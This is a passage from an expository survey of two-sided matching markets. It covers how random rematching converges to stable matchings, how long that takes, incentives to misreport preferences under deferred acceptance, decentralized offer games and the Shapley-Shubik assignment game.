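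Rudov lists other versions of the theorem, for markets where agents on both sides can have several partners (Kojima and Ünver) and for markets where agents do not know everyone's preferences. Chen, Fujishige and Yang (2016), in *Random Decentralized Market Processes for Stable Job Matchings with Competitive Salaries*, prove convergence for firms and workers who also settle salaries.

### Agents who meet only through a network

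All these results assume that the members of a blocking pair can find each other. Hoefer and Wagner drop this assumption. In their model, agents belong to a fixed network of acquaintances, and two agents can match only if they know each other directly or through one intermediary, who may be a current partner. For example, a worker can meet a firm through someone she knows or through her current employer. A matching is *locally stable* if no blocking pair can match under this rule.

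Agents may never reach a locally stable matching, even though every stable matching is locally stable. An agent who leaves a partner also loses the contacts that came through that partner, so a pair that could have met earlier may no longer be able to. Hoefer and Wagner construct a market in which agents who all start unmatched cannot reach a locally stable matching, whatever order they move in. Deciding whether a path to one exists is NP-hard, and in some markets even the shortest path is exponentially long.

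If firms have no links among themselves, letting each firm contact its most recent partner other than its current one restores a path to local stability from every matching. Memory does not help in general if only the workers have it, or if all agents remember only the best partner they have had. That partner may not want to return, and remembering her leaves no room to remember someone who would. If each agent instead remembers a former partner drawn at random in every round, random rematching reaches local stability with probability one, even when both sides have links among themselves.

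## How long rematching takes and where it ends

Biró and Norman show that from any matching, some path leads to a stable one in at most as many rematches as the number of acceptable pairs times the number of agents. With eight firms and eight workers who all accept one another, the limit is 64 × 16, or 1,024 rematches. Agents who rematch at random do not know this path. Roth and Vande Vate proved that they still reach a stable matching with probability one, but they may take much longer.

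### A market that drifts away from stability

Ackermann, Goldberg and colleagues (2010), in *Uncoordinated Two-Sided Matching Markets*, constructed a family of markets in which the time rematching takes to reach a stable matching grows exponentially with the size of the market. Each market has $n$ firms and $n$ workers, numbered round a circle. Firm $i$ ranks worker $i$ first, then the others in order round the circle. Worker $j$ ranks firm $j+1$ first, then $j+2$ and so on, with firm $j$ last. For $n=2$ this is the two-firm example, and for $n=3$ it is the earlier market with three stable matchings.

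In these markets, if a firm ranks a worker in place $k$, she ranks the firm in place $n+1-k$, so the more a firm likes a worker, the less she likes the firm. A matching that gives every firm its $k$-th choice is stable, because any worker a firm prefers to its own likes her current firm better. There is one such matching for each $k$, and Ackermann and colleagues prove that no others are stable.

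So the market settles only when every firm has a worker of the same rank on its own list. Suppose it is close to this, with at least 15 in 16 firms matched to their $k$-th choice, and at least one firm and one worker unmatched.

- *Pairs that lead away.* There are $k-1$ firms that rank the unmatched worker above their $k$-th choice, and $n-k$ workers who would leave a $k$-th-choice match for the unmatched firm. One of these numbers is at least about half of $n$. Even after subtracting agents who are not in the majority, at least $7n/16$ blocking pairs would break up a majority match.
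- *Pairs that lead back.* Only a firm outside the majority can join it, and each such firm has just one $k$-th choice. At most $n/16$ blocking pairs add to the majority, and at most one more leaves nobody alone.

In a large market, a step away is therefore at least 3.5 times as likely as a step back. To be safe, Ackermann and colleagues count every step back as a gain of two firms. The majority then grows no faster than a random walk that falls by one with probability 7/9 and rises by two with probability 2/9. This walk falls by a third of a place per step on average, but it has to climb $n/16$ places. Its chance of climbing $h$ places before it falls back to its starting point shrinks roughly like $1.44^{-h}$, so the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with $n$. For some constant $c>0$, the market needs at least $2^{cn}$ rematches with probability at least $1-2^{-cn}$. Nearly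 every starting matching leads to the same difficulty.

Biró and Norman calculated the expected number of rematches in small markets, using a program that analyses random processes. Everyone starts alone, and every blocking pair is equally likely to form next:

| Agents on each side | Circular market | Random rankings (average of 1,000 markets) | Same ranking on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | 11.0 | 11.3 |
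| 5 | 97 | 17.5 | 17.7 |
| 6 | 417 | 27.4 | 25.8 |
| 7 | 2,220 | 42.8 | 36.0 |
| 8 | 14,388 | not calculated | 48.6 |

The circular market is an extreme case. None of the random markets with seven agents on each side needed more than 171 rematches on average. The opposed preferences of the two sides are a more likely cause than the number of stable matchings, since the circular market has only seven and some of those random markets had nine. Biró and Norman cite simulations by James Boudreau in which markets took exponentially long when agents preferred those who did not prefer them.

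Biró and Norman conclude that slow convergence is unexpected in an average market, but their figures do not show that average markets stay fast as they grow. With random rankings, each extra agent per side multiplies the convergence time by between 1.56 and 1.59, and a constant factor means exponential growth. When everyone on a side has the same ranking, the factor falls steadily from 1.56 to 1.35 as the market grows. The figures cover only four market sizes, which is too few to settle the question.

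### When one side makes its best offers

Ackermann and colleagues prove that rematching reaches a stable matching within $n^2$ steps if everyone starts unmatched and only firms propose, each to the best worker who would accept it. This holds whatever order the firms move in.

At the start no firm is matched, so no matched firm can improve, and each move keeps this true. When an unmatched firm takes the best worker willing to join it, it has no better option left. The other matched firms gain no new options, because the only worker whose match has changed is now harder to attract. So only unmatched firms move. They are in effect running deferred acceptance but skipping workers who would refuse them, so the earlier limit of $n^2$ offers applies.

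The limit depends on both conditions. If firms may also settle for a worker who is not the best available, they can reach any other matching from the empty one, including one from which recovery is slow. If firms start with partners, a firm may leave its worker for a better one. The abandoned worker then moves down her list, and the limit no longer holds.

Ackermann and colleagues show that random best offers can take exponentially long from such a start. In their example, a block of neighbouring firms is matched to the wrong workers, and the block moves along the market as the firms at its two ends rematch. As the block leaves one end of the market, a new block of similar size almost always forms at the other. This example needs a specially chosen starting matching, which the circular market does not.

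### Why mutual first choices speed things up

Markets with aligned preferences, or where everyone on one side has the same ranking, settle quickly from any starting matching, even if both sides act and the pair that rematches is chosen at random. This is because we can remove a pair who are each other's first choice, then repeat this among those who remain until nobody is left.

If firm $f_1$ and worker $w_1$ rank each other first in a market of $n$ firms and $n$ workers, they are a blocking pair until they match. There are never more than $n^2$ blocking pairs, so if each step matches one chosen uniformly at random, $f_1$ and $w_1$ match with probability at least $1/n^2$ at each step. The expected wait is therefore at most $n^2$ steps, after which they stay matched because neither prefers anyone else.

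Now let $f_2$ and $w_2$ be each other's first choice among the rest. The only partners they could prefer are $f_1$ and $w_1$, who are no longer available, so the same argument applies. Repeating it for all $n$ pairs gives an expected total of at most

$$n \cdot n^2 = n^3.$$

A closer count lowers this bound. After $k$ pairs have settled in this order, blocking pairs can involve only the remaining $n-k$ firms and $n-k$ workers, so the next wait is at most $(n-k)^2$. The total is at most $n^2 + (n-1)^2 + \dots + 1$, or about $n^3/3$. For the hiring example, the new bound is 14 steps. With eight agents on each side it is 204, more than four times the 48.6 that Biró and Norman calculated for common rankings.

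If some blocking pairs are up to $\kappa$ times as likely as others, the bounds grow by the same factor. The order of moves must still be random, though. Ackermann and colleagues cite a result by Fabien Mathieu that someone who chose the order could make even a market with aligned preferences take exponentially long. They also extend the fast result to agents who can have several partners, if each agent replaces partners one at a time and gains from each replacement.

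### How a few extra agents slow recovery

Rudov proved that adding a few agents can make this fast recovery exponentially slow. For any market with a unique stable matching and any small share $\delta$, say one per cent, one can add at most that share of new agents to each side so that recovery takes exponentially long, even though the stable matching is still unique and every original agent keeps the same stable partner. This holds whenever at least some fixed share of firms, however small, starts without its stable partner. It also holds if agents always choose the best partner available to them.

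In Rudov's construction, everyone, old or new, prefers every original agent to every new one. This doesn't disrupt the stable matching, because the original agents are matched with one another. But if an original firm loses its worker, it would rather take a new worker than stay alone, and every new worker would leave her own firm for it. Only one match returns the firm to its stable partner, while it could match with any of the new workers instead.

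The new agents' preferences among themselves have a similar effect. For every agent except one on each side, at least a fixed share $\eta$ of the other side prefer that agent to their stable partners. Suppose that $\eta$ is ten per cent and only one per cent of firms are without their stable partners. If an agent other than the two exceptions is alone, about $0.09n$ blocking pairs or more would break up a stable partnership, while at most $0.01n$ would restore one. The odds against progress are about nine to one, and they get worse as the market approaches stability. As in the circular market, the process is a walk that drifts strongly away from stability.

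Some markets in which agents agree about almost everyone also have this property. Complete agreement on one side guarantees recovery within about $n^3$ steps, but near agreement does not. So even when firms mostly want the same workers, the market may not settle quickly.

The theorem concerns growth, so it gives little information about a market of a given size. One per cent of 1,000 firms is ten, and ten new firms and workers may not delay recovery for long. The theorem also doesn't imply that real newcomers have such awkward preferences. Rudov's simulations are more informative on this point. For each market size, he generated 1,000 random markets with a unique stable matching. In each market, he separated one stable pair and followed 300 paths back to the stable matching. Recovery time rose steeply with market size, possibly exponentially, and many agents had the wrong partners for much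 of that time. The same happened when one side of the market was larger, even twice as large.

### Where the process ends

In a market with several stable matchings, a small disturbance can also change the outcome. Suppose the two-firm example is in its firm-optimal matching, F1-W1 and F2-W2, and then F2 and W2 separate. There are two blocking pairs, each equally likely to form next:

- F2 and W2 get back together, and the market returns to the firm-optimal matching.
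- W1 leaves F1 for F2. Now F1 and W2 are alone, and the market is one match away from the worker-optimal matching.

Let $p$ be the probability that the market ends at the stable matching it did not start from. After W1's move, the market is in the mirror image of its earlier position, so it reaches the worker-optimal matching with probability $1-p$. Therefore

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p), \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

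One separation gives a one-in-three chance that both firms end up with their last choice.

Rudov shows that this is typical. In a market with equal numbers on both sides, where everyone accepts everyone, any unstable matching can lead to any stable matching unless the market has a certain kind of closed group. He calls such a group a *fragment*. It consists of equal numbers of firms and workers, fewer than the whole market, who have a matching among themselves with two properties:

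1. No firm and worker in the group block it.
2. Every member prefers its partner to everyone outside the group.

Once the members are matched in this way, none of them will ever leave. A fragment is *trivial* if all stable matchings of the whole market match its members the same way. A pair who rank each other first form a trivial fragment, because every stable matching pairs them. Only a non-trivial fragment can keep the market from reaching some of its stable matchings.

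The market made of ten copies of the two-firm example has such fragments. Everyone prefers the agents in their own copy to those in other copies, so each copy is a fragment. Each is non-trivial because it has two stable matchings. If F2 and W2 separate in one copy, that copy may switch to its other stable matching, but the remaining nine cannot change.

If there are no non-trivial fragments, a separation can spread. Suppose firm $f$ and worker $w$ were matched to each other in a stable matching and have separated, and another firm $g$ prefers $w$ to its own worker.

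1. Since $w$ is alone, she joins $g$, and $g$'s worker is left alone.
2. Because the original matching was stable, $w$ prefers $f$ to $g$. She returns to $f$, and $g$ is alone too.

Now $f$ and $w$ are together again, and $g$ and its worker are apart. The separation can keep moving from pair to pair unless it reaches a fragment, which is a group whose members want nobody outside it.

Rematching reaches a different stable matching only if a suitable pair separates. The firm in that pair then makes offers further down its list, and each firm that loses a worker does the same. If the chain ends with the abandoned worker matched to a firm she prefers to her old one, the new matching is stable. McVitie and Wilson proved that repeating this operation from the firm-optimal matching produces every stable matching, and Rudov shows that rematching can imitate it.

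In his simulations with random rankings, the share of markets with a non-trivial fragment rose until there were seven agents on each side, then fell, and never passed 20 per cent. Fragments are probably more common where preferences are local, since people in one town or trade may want nobody from outside it.

A market that can reach every stable matching may still be unlikely to move far, so Rudov also measured how often markets returned to their original matching. After a single pair was separated, markets with 14 agents on each side and more than one stable matching returned only 40 to 50 per cent of the time. In the other runs, a substantial share of agents ended up with new partners. The firm-optimal and worker-optimal matchings were less likely to recover than a stable matching picked at random, which matters because central matching offices often aim for one of those two.

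When everyone starts alone, rematching seems more likely to end in a compromise than at either extreme. In the three-firm market with three stable matchings, Biró and Norman calculated a 56 per cent chance of the median matching and 22 per cent for each extreme. In one of Knuth's markets, with four participants on each side and ten stable matchings, the two extremes have a 5.8 per cent chance each, and two matchings in between have 16 per cent each. But Boudreau found markets in which the median matching is not the most likely.

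The outcome also depends on how agents arrive. If they enter one at a time and the market settles after each arrival, the last to enter always gets its best stable partner. In the three-firm market, nobody has their best stable partner in the median matching, so that matching never occurs, and each extreme matching occurs with probability one half.

### Inferring preferences from observed matches

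Economists often work backwards from matches to preferences, as Boyd and colleagues did for teachers and public schools. They assume that the matches they observe are stable. If another school would replace one of its teachers with a given teacher, she must prefer her current school, because otherwise she and the other school would be a blocking pair. By combining many such comparisons, economists can infer what teachers and schools value.

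Convergence with probability one is weak support for this assumption. If recovery takes longer than the time between retirements, new posts and other disturbances, the market may never be stable when anyone observes it. Some teachers will then be at schools they would leave for another that wants them, and anyone using the method will mistake chance placements for preferences. The assumption is safer where there are reasons to expect fast recovery, such as when preferences are nearly aligned and there is evidence that few agents are mismatched, or when the market starts afresh each year with offers from one side.

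A market with several stable matchings poses a different problem. The comparisons remain valid in each matching, but even an economist who knew everyone's exact ranking might be unable to predict from the rankings alone which one the market would reach after a single resignation.

### What the step counts leave out

These results measure time in rematches. A large market can make many matches in a day, so a thousand rematches need not take long. But with $n$ agents on each side, at most $n$ pairs can form at once, so exponential growth in the number of rematches still means exponential growth in time. Simultaneous rematching may even prevent convergence. Rudov tried several processes that match many blocking pairs at once and found that none was certain to reach stability.

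The agents in the model also rematch unusually readily. An unmatched firm takes any acceptable worker who will come, and a matched worker leaves for the slightest improvement. If moving took money or effort, many of the pairs that lead away from stability would never form, because the gain would be too small. Rematching could then stop sooner, leaving a few blocking pairs that are not worth acting on. Firms would also avoid many of the detours in Rudov's construction if they waited a little for their old workers to return.

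The agents also don't learn, so a firm may take the same worker, lose her and take her again any number of times. Hoefer's *Local Matching Dynamics in Social Networks* shows that when agents can meet only through a network, random rematching can take exponentially long even with aligned preferences. A short path still always exists if each agent has one partner and can meet contacts of contacts. If agents occasionally remember a former partner picked at random, the expected time becomes polynomial.

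Agents who follow a common plan can do better still. In a model by Chen, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Decentralized Dynamic Stable Matching*, firms know only their own rankings, the time since they arrived and the answers to their own offers. They periodically rerun deferred acceptance and then keep the result for a while, in case someone has left unannounced. With $K$ workers, the number of rounds that the market spends outside the firm-optimal matching is at most of the order of

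$$t_* + K^2 \log T,$$

where $t_*$ is the time of the last arrival or departure and $T$ is the total number of rounds. This is a protocol for agents who obey it, and nothing in the result shows that self-interested firms would.

Actual behaviour probably lies between random rematching and a common plan. In laboratory markets with a unique stable matching, Echenique and colleagues counted 15.9 matches on average, compared with 36.4 in simulations of random rematching. *Strategic Decentralized Matching* (Ferdowsian, Niederle and Yariv, 2025) finds that strategic agents with aligned preferences can also reach stability much faster.

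## Whether self-interested agents propose in order of preference

Deferred acceptance reaches a stable matching if firms work down their true rankings and workers hold the best offer they have. Self-interested agents will do this only if nothing else serves them better. A firm might skip a worker who seems sure to refuse, and a worker might turn down a decent offer in the hope of a better one. In *The Economics of Matching*, Roth (1982) asked whether agents would follow their true preferences, both in markets where they submit rankings to a central office and in markets where they make offers themselves. The case with a central office is simpler because each agent chooses only once, when it submits a ranking.

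### Why proposers can report truthfully

Suppose the office runs deferred acceptance with firms proposing. Roth and, independently, Dubins and Freedman proved that telling the truth is a dominant strategy for every firm. A firm can never get a better worker by misreporting its ranking, whatever the other agents report.

The original proofs were difficult, but a short proof is possible using the theorem that the same agents are unmatched in every stable matching. Suppose firm $f$ gets worker $w$ by submitting a false ranking while everyone else's report stays fixed.

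1. If $f$ listed only $w$, the same matching would still be stable for the reports, because $f$ would have the one worker on its list. So $f$ has a partner in every matching that is stable for these reports.
2. Now let $f$ submit its true ranking, cut off just below $w$. If $f$ were alone in the result, that matching would also be stable when $f$ lists only $w$, since removing names from a list creates no new blocking pairs. This contradicts step 1, so $f$ gets $w$ or someone it likes better.
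3. Restoring the names below $w$ changes nothing, because $f$ never gets that far down its list. The full true ranking therefore also gets $f$ a worker at least as good as $w$.

A firm can safely propose to its favourites first because nobody further down its list commits to another firm in the meantime. This is no longer safe if workers accept immediately. In the hiring example, A then ends up with z, but it could get y by pretending she was its first choice.

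Dubins and Freedman also proved that no group of firms can misreport their preferences in a way that makes every member better off. But a firm can help others by misreporting without ending up worse off itself. In Roth's example, two firms would like to swap workers, but a third firm's offers keep them from getting their first choices. If the third firm lists only the worker it ends up with anyway, the other two get the workers they want most. Roth points out that if either of them paid the third firm a penny, it would be better off too.

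The theorem does not extend to firms with several posts. Suppose a large firm has two posts and ranks the workers i, j, k, while a small firm has one post and ranks them j, i, k. Worker j prefers the large firm and i prefers the small one. If the large firm is truthful, it makes offers to i and j. The small firm tries j, who refuses, and then hires i away from the large firm, which ends up with j and k. If the large firm instead skips j and makes offers to i and k, the small firm gets j immediately and never approaches i. The large firm then has i and k instead of j and k, which it prefers. Roth also cites a proof by Tayfun Sönmez that no stable procedure always gives firms a reason to report their true number of posts.

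### Why no stable procedure is safe for everyone

Workers can gain by misreporting when firms propose. In the two-firm example, true reports give F1 its favourite, W1, and F2 its favourite, W2, although W1 prefers F2 and W2 prefers F1. Now suppose W1 declares F1 unacceptable:

1. F1 makes an offer to W1, and F2 makes one to W2.
2. W1 rejects F1, and W2 holds F2's offer.
3. F1 turns to W2, who prefers it and drops F2.
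4. F2 turns to W1, who holds its offer, and the procedure ends.

W1 now has her first choice. Her false report leaves F1-W2, F2-W1 as the only stable matching, so any procedure that always yields a stable matching must choose it. If a procedure instead picks the workers' favourite matching when everyone is truthful, F1 can gain in the same way by declaring W2 unacceptable. This proves Roth's impossibility theorem: no procedure that always yields a stable matching makes truthfulness a dominant strategy for every agent.

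W1 has to know a lot about the market to try this. If W2 actually preferred F2, she would refuse F1 in step 3, and W1 would end up with no job.

Roth cites a theorem of Demange, Gale and Sotomayor that an agent who lies while the others are truthful can never do better than its best stable partner. Lying therefore gains nothing for agents who already have that partner, though others can get theirs by cutting off their list just below that partner. The temptation to lie depends on how many agents have several stable partners, and in the simulated markets with one extra worker, only about one firm in eight did.

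### Offers as moves in a game

Without a central office, agents have many more options than any ranking can express. A firm can wait, repeat an offer or choose its next move in light of who has left the market. Ferdowsian and colleagues model such a market as a game in which everyone prefers any partner to none. Each period has three stages:

1. A firm that has not hired anyone and has no offer on hold may make one offer to any unmatched worker, or leave the market.
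2. Each worker sees the offers made to her. She can reject offers, hold any number of them, or accept one. Acceptance is final, and the pair leaves the market.
3. Firms learn the answers to their own offers, and everyone learns who has matched or left.

A match in period $t$ is worth $\delta^t$ times its full value, where $\delta$ is at most 1. If $\delta$ is below 1, the same match is worth less the later it forms. $\delta$ can also represent the chance that the market survives another period.

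Aligned preferences make the stable matching unique, both in the whole market and among those left after some pairs depart. Without alignment, early departures can lead to an unstable matching even when the whole market has only one stable matching. Ferdowsian and colleagues give an example, closely resembling Roth's, in which two of three firms would like to swap workers. If the third firm goes straight to the worker it would end up with, the remaining four agents are in the same position as those in the two-firm example. They may settle on the matching that gives both firms their first choice, although the departed firm and one of the workers would have blocked it.

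### When everyone knows everyone's preferences

With complete information, all agents can work out the stable matching. It is an equilibrium for each firm to make an offer to its stable partner in the first period and for each worker to accept the best offer she gets. But there can be other equilibria, as in a market with these pair values:

| | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
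| W2 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| W3 | 7 | 3 | 11 | 15 |
| W4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

The stable matching pairs each firm with the worker of the same number. If agents are patient enough, there is also an equilibrium in which F2 hires W1 and F4 hires W4 in period 1, and then F1 hires W2 and F3 hires W3. F2 and W2 block this outcome, since their match is worth 6, while F2 gets 5 and W2 gets 2.

W2 would refuse an offer from F2, so F2 does not approach her. If F2 fails to hire W1 in period 1, F3's strategy is to make W2 an offer in period 2, and W2 would rather wait for F3, a match worth 10. F3 would be worse off carrying out this plan, because it could have W3, who is worth 11 to it. But as long as F2 hires W1, F3 never has to act on the plan.

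Ferdowsian and colleagues rule out such plans by removing weakly dominated strategies, those that never do better than some particular alternative and sometimes do worse. Removing them once is not enough here, but removing them repeatedly leaves only the stable matching. When agents lose by waiting, F4 and W4, who are each other's first choice, match in period 1. W3 can therefore expect nothing better than F3 and will accept its offer immediately, so F3 makes her one. The same reasoning applies to F2 and W2, then to F1 and W1, so everyone matches in period 1.

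This is a lot to ask of real agents. F1 and W1 must follow a chain of reasoning about three other pairs, and in a market of a hundred pairs the chain could be a hundred steps long.

### When preferences are private

Now suppose each agent knows only its own values and the probabilities of the possible markets. If agents lose nothing by waiting, they can imitate deferred acceptance. Firms make offers in order of preference. Each worker holds the best offer received so far and accepts it once it comes from the worker's favourite among the firms still in the market. With aligned preferences, some firm and worker are always each other's favourite among those who remain, so at least one pair matches in every period.

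Nobody gains by departing from these strategies. In the two-firm example, W1 gained because her refusal set off a chain of offers that brought her a better one, but such chains cannot occur when preferences are aligned. A worker gains nothing by accepting early, because her best offer can only improve. A firm cannot gain by skipping names, for the same reason as when a central office runs the matching. As before, the equilibrium outcome is the stable matching, and it is the only outcome that survives the repeated removal of dominated strategies.

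If delay is costly as well, agents may have two reasons to abandon their rankings.

Ferdowsian and colleagues imagine two workers, Adrian and Bailey, and two firms, here called P and Q. Both firms prefer Adrian and both workers prefer P. Under deferred acceptance, Q makes an offer to Adrian, loses him to P and hires Bailey a period later. If Q can foresee this, it does better to save time by making its first offer to Bailey, who should accept.

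That shortcut is harmless, since it leads to the same matching sooner. It becomes risky for stability when Q is unsure. Suppose Adrian is worth 3 to Q and Bailey 2, Bailey would accept Q immediately, and there is a probability $q$ that Adrian actually prefers Q to P. Trying Adrian first gives Q an expected $3q\delta + 2(1-q)\delta^2$, while going straight to Bailey gives $2\delta$. So Q tries Adrian first only if

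$$q > \frac{2-2\delta}{3-2\delta}.$$

The threshold is about 9 per cent with $\delta = 0.95$ and 2 per cent with $\delta = 0.99$. Below the threshold, Q skips Adrian, and if he does prefer Q, the two end up as a blocking pair.

*Misleading others.* A firm may also make an offer out of order to change what a worker believes about the market. In Ferdowsian and colleagues' example, four markets are possible. Two of them are:

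| | Market 1: W1 | W2 | W3 | Market 2: W1 | W2 | W3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| F2 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| F3 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

F2 and W2 are a stable pair in both markets. The other stable pairs are F1-W1 and F3-W3 in market 1, and F1-W3 and F3-W1 in market 2. W1's values for the firms are the same in both markets, so she cannot tell which market she is in, but F1 can. Suppose an equilibrium always led to the stable matching.

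- In market 1, W1 would get a single offer in period 1, from F1. F1 starts with her because its own values do not rule out one of the other possible markets, in which she would accept it immediately.
- In market 2, she would get no offer in period 1. F1 would go straight to W3, who ranks it first. F3 would start with W2, who would accept it at once in another market that F3 cannot rule out, and would turn to W1 only in period 2.
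- If W1 gets an offer from F1 alone in period 1, she therefore concludes that she is in market 1 and accepts, since waiting would only cost her time.
- F1 can take advantage of this in market 2 by making its offer to W1 instead of W3. She accepts, and F1 gets a match worth 5 instead of 4.

The result is unstable because F3 and W1 would both prefer a match with each other, worth 6, to what they have. So no equilibrium gives the stable matching in all four markets, even if delay reduces payoffs by only a tiny amount.

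### Why more uncertainty can help

Ferdowsian and colleagues add a fifth possible market, in which W1 again gets a lone offer from F1 in period 1, but her stable partner is F2. F2 makes its first offer to W2, loses her to F3, and then makes an offer to W1. W1 can therefore no longer conclude from a lone offer that F1 is the best she can expect, so she holds the offer instead of accepting it, and F1 no longer has a reason to mislead her in market 2.

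The general result covers markets with *rich* uncertainty, meaning that every possible set of aligned preferences has positive probability. If agents in such a market are patient enough, there is an equilibrium that leads to the stable matching whatever the true preferences are. Agents can infer very little from the timing of an offer, because many different markets could produce the same timing. A firm that skips a worker therefore always runs some risk of missing a better match, and for a patient firm that risk outweighs the time saved.

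The smaller the probabilities, the more patient agents must be. In the example of Adrian and Bailey, a one-in-a-million chance that Adrian prefers Q would matter to Q only if waiting a period reduced its payoff by less than about one part in two million. Rich uncertainty does not guarantee that agents play this equilibrium. If one market is much more likely than all others, firms may make offers only to their stable partners in that market, and agents who are not matched at once may give up. For some payoffs this is also an equilibrium, and the outcome can be unstable when the true market is a different one.

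Ferdowsian and colleagues simulated markets with random aligned preferences to see how long their equilibrium takes to reach the stable matching. With 100 firms and 100 workers, it took about 7 periods on average, although it could have taken up to 100. Random rematching took about 175 periods, in a version where every firm can make an offer in each period to a randomly chosen worker it prefers to its current one.

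Most of this difference probably comes from orderly search rather than clever strategy. The 7 periods are the number of rounds that deferred acceptance needs in these markets. In the equilibrium, firms do not repeat offers that workers have refused, and matched pairs stay together, whereas in random rematching firms can lose workers and start again.

### Offers that workers must answer at once

Other rules give workers more power. *Decentralized job matching* (Haeringer and Wooders, 2011) studies a game in which workers cannot hold offers. A worker who accepts an offer leaves the market with the firm, and a firm cannot repeat an offer that a worker has refused. Workers answer one after another, and everyone knows all preferences and sees all earlier moves.

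Nash equilibrium rules out very little here, just as in the game of written notes. An earlier version, *Decentralized Job Matching* (Haeringer and Wooders, 2003), proves that every individually rational matching is a Nash equilibrium outcome. Subgame perfect equilibrium is more useful because it requires each agent's plan to be a best reply at every point in the game, even at points that play never reaches. Its only outcome is the worker-optimal matching, although the firms make all the offers.

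The two-firm example shows why. Suppose F1 makes an offer to W1, F2 makes one to W2, and W1 answers first. If W1 refuses, W2 can refuse as well. F1 must then turn to W2 and F2 to W1, which gives both workers their first choice. W1 can foresee that W2 will refuse, so she refuses. Workers who can foresee later moves therefore don't need to hold offers. The firms cannot stop the workers from getting their first choices by changing the order of their offers, and Haeringer and Wooders find that making offers in order of preference is a weakly dominant strategy for firms.

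If the workers answer simultaneously, they may fail to coordinate. When W2 accepts F2, W1 has to accept F1, because F2 is taken and F1 will not propose again. The firm-optimal matching is then also an equilibrium outcome. With three agents on each side, even an unstable matching can be an equilibrium outcome. In Haeringer and Wooders' example, a firm does not propose to a worker with whom it forms a blocking pair, because all workers would respond by accepting only their worker-optimal partners, which would leave the firm with its last choice.

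These results depend on the rules of the game. *Subgame Perfect Equilibria of Sequential Matching Games* (Kawase, Yamaguchi and Yokoi, 2018) also studies offers that workers must accept or reject irrevocably, but in its game only the workers act strategically. That game also has a unique subgame perfect equilibrium, though the outcome need not be stable.

### One random proposer at a time

Pais (2008), in *Incentives in decentralized random matching markets*, instead lets workers keep an offer until a better one comes. The game can start from any matching. It repeatedly picks a firm at random, and that firm may make an offer even if it already has a worker, but never to the same worker twice. In the paper's 2005 version, agents see only the events that affect them directly.

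The order of offers can decide the outcome. Suppose F1 employs W2, who ranks the firms F1, F3, F2. F3 makes her an offer, and she refuses. F1 then replaces her with W1, whom it prefers, and W2 has to take F2. She and F3 would now both gain by matching, but F3 will not make her another offer.

W2 could have avoided this by accepting F3 and refusing everyone afterwards, which would guarantee her F3 or better. Her behaviour is therefore not an equilibrium in Pais's sense, which requires that no agent can raise its chance of getting a partner at or above any given place in its ranking. Pais proves that if firms follow their true rankings in such an equilibrium, every possible outcome is stable. When everyone starts unmatched, any stable matching can be reached with certainty in such an equilibrium.

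But the theorem does not show that firms will follow their true rankings. In other equilibria, each firm considers only one worker, and these equilibria can produce any individually rational matching when everyone starts unmatched. Pais defends truthful behaviour on practical grounds. Some employers must follow objective criteria such as exam scores, and a hiring committee may find it easier to agree on a list and work down it than to debate strategy before every offer.

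Yazıcı (2022), in *Decentralized Matching at Senior-Level*, studies a similar game for senior jobs, in which a firm can fire a worker to make an offer to someone else. In equilibrium, either every order of offers leads to the same matching, or the workers disagree about which of the possible matchings is worst.

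## What side payments change

Many real employers can raise a worker's wage to keep her from leaving, but firms in the games described so far cannot. A side payment is money or another transferable good that one partner gives the other as a condition of the match. With side payments, agents negotiate both who pairs up and how partners share what they produce.

### The assignment game

The standard model comes from Shapley and Shubik, in *The Assignment Game I* (1971). Every firm $f$ and worker $w$ have a surplus $a_{fw} \ge 0$, which is what they would gain in total by matching instead of staying alone. If they match, they can divide it however they like, and all agents care only about how much they get. An outcome consists of a matching, a payoff $u_f$ for each firm and a payoff $v_w$ for each worker. It is stable if

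- partners divide exactly their surplus, so that $u_f + v_w = a_{fw}$, and unmatched agents get zero,
- no payoff is negative, and
- $u_f + v_w \ge a_{fw}$ for every firm and worker who are not partners.

The last condition rules out blocking pairs. If the combined payoffs of a firm and a worker were less than the surplus they could create together, they could both gain by matching and sharing the difference.

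Here is a market with two firms and two workers:

| | W1 | W2 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 10 | 7 |
| F2 | 8 | 3 |

Suppose first that partners must share equally. F1 and W1 each get 5 by matching, more than either could get with anyone else, so they match. F2 and W2 then match and get 1.5 each, so the two pairs produce 13 in total. The other matching, F1-W2 and F2-W1, would produce 15. But F1 would get only 3.5 and W1 only 4, so they would leave their partners for each other.

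If partners can divide their surplus freely, the matching that produces 15 can be stable. F1 and W1 could produce 10 together, so they will leave their partners unless their shares add up to at least 10. Suppose each gets 5. F1 keeps 5 of the 7 it produces with W2, who gets 2, and W1 gets 5 of the 8 she produces with F2, which keeps 3. F1 and W1 would then gain nothing by matching with each other. F2 and W2 wouldn't gain either, because their shares already total 5 and they could produce only 3 together.

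### Why stability now gives the greatest total

Under equal sharing, switching to the better matching would make F1 and W1 lose 2.5 in total, while F2 and W2 would gain 4.5. F2 and W2 cannot pass on any of their gain, so the switch cannot last. With side payments, F2 and W2 can compensate F1 and W1 and still be better off.

In every assignment game, a stable matching produces at least as much total surplus as any other matching. Under the stable payoffs, each pair in that other matching has at least the surplus it could produce together, and nobody has less than zero. The other matching therefore cannot produce more than the sum of everyone's stable payoffs, which equals what the stable matching produces. In the example, F1 and W2 need at least 7 between them and F2 and W1 need at least 8, so a matching that produces only 13 cannot satisfy both pairs.

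It remains to show that the best matching always produces enough to keep every pair from leaving. Shapley and Shubik proved this with linear programming. They looked for the smallest sum of nonnegative payoffs that satisfies $u_f + v_w \ge a_{fw}$ for every pair. This problem is the dual of finding the matching with the greatest total surplus, and by the duality theorem the two problems have the same value:

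$$\min\Big(\sum_f u_f + \sum_w v_w\Big) = \max_\mu \sum_{f \text{ matched}} a_{f\mu(f)}.$$

The best matching therefore produces exactly the smallest sum that keeps everyone in place.

The argument assumes that a unit of money is worth the same to everyone. If it is worth more to a poor worker than to a rich firm, the matching with the greatest surplus may not produce the greatest welfare.

### How far the division can vary

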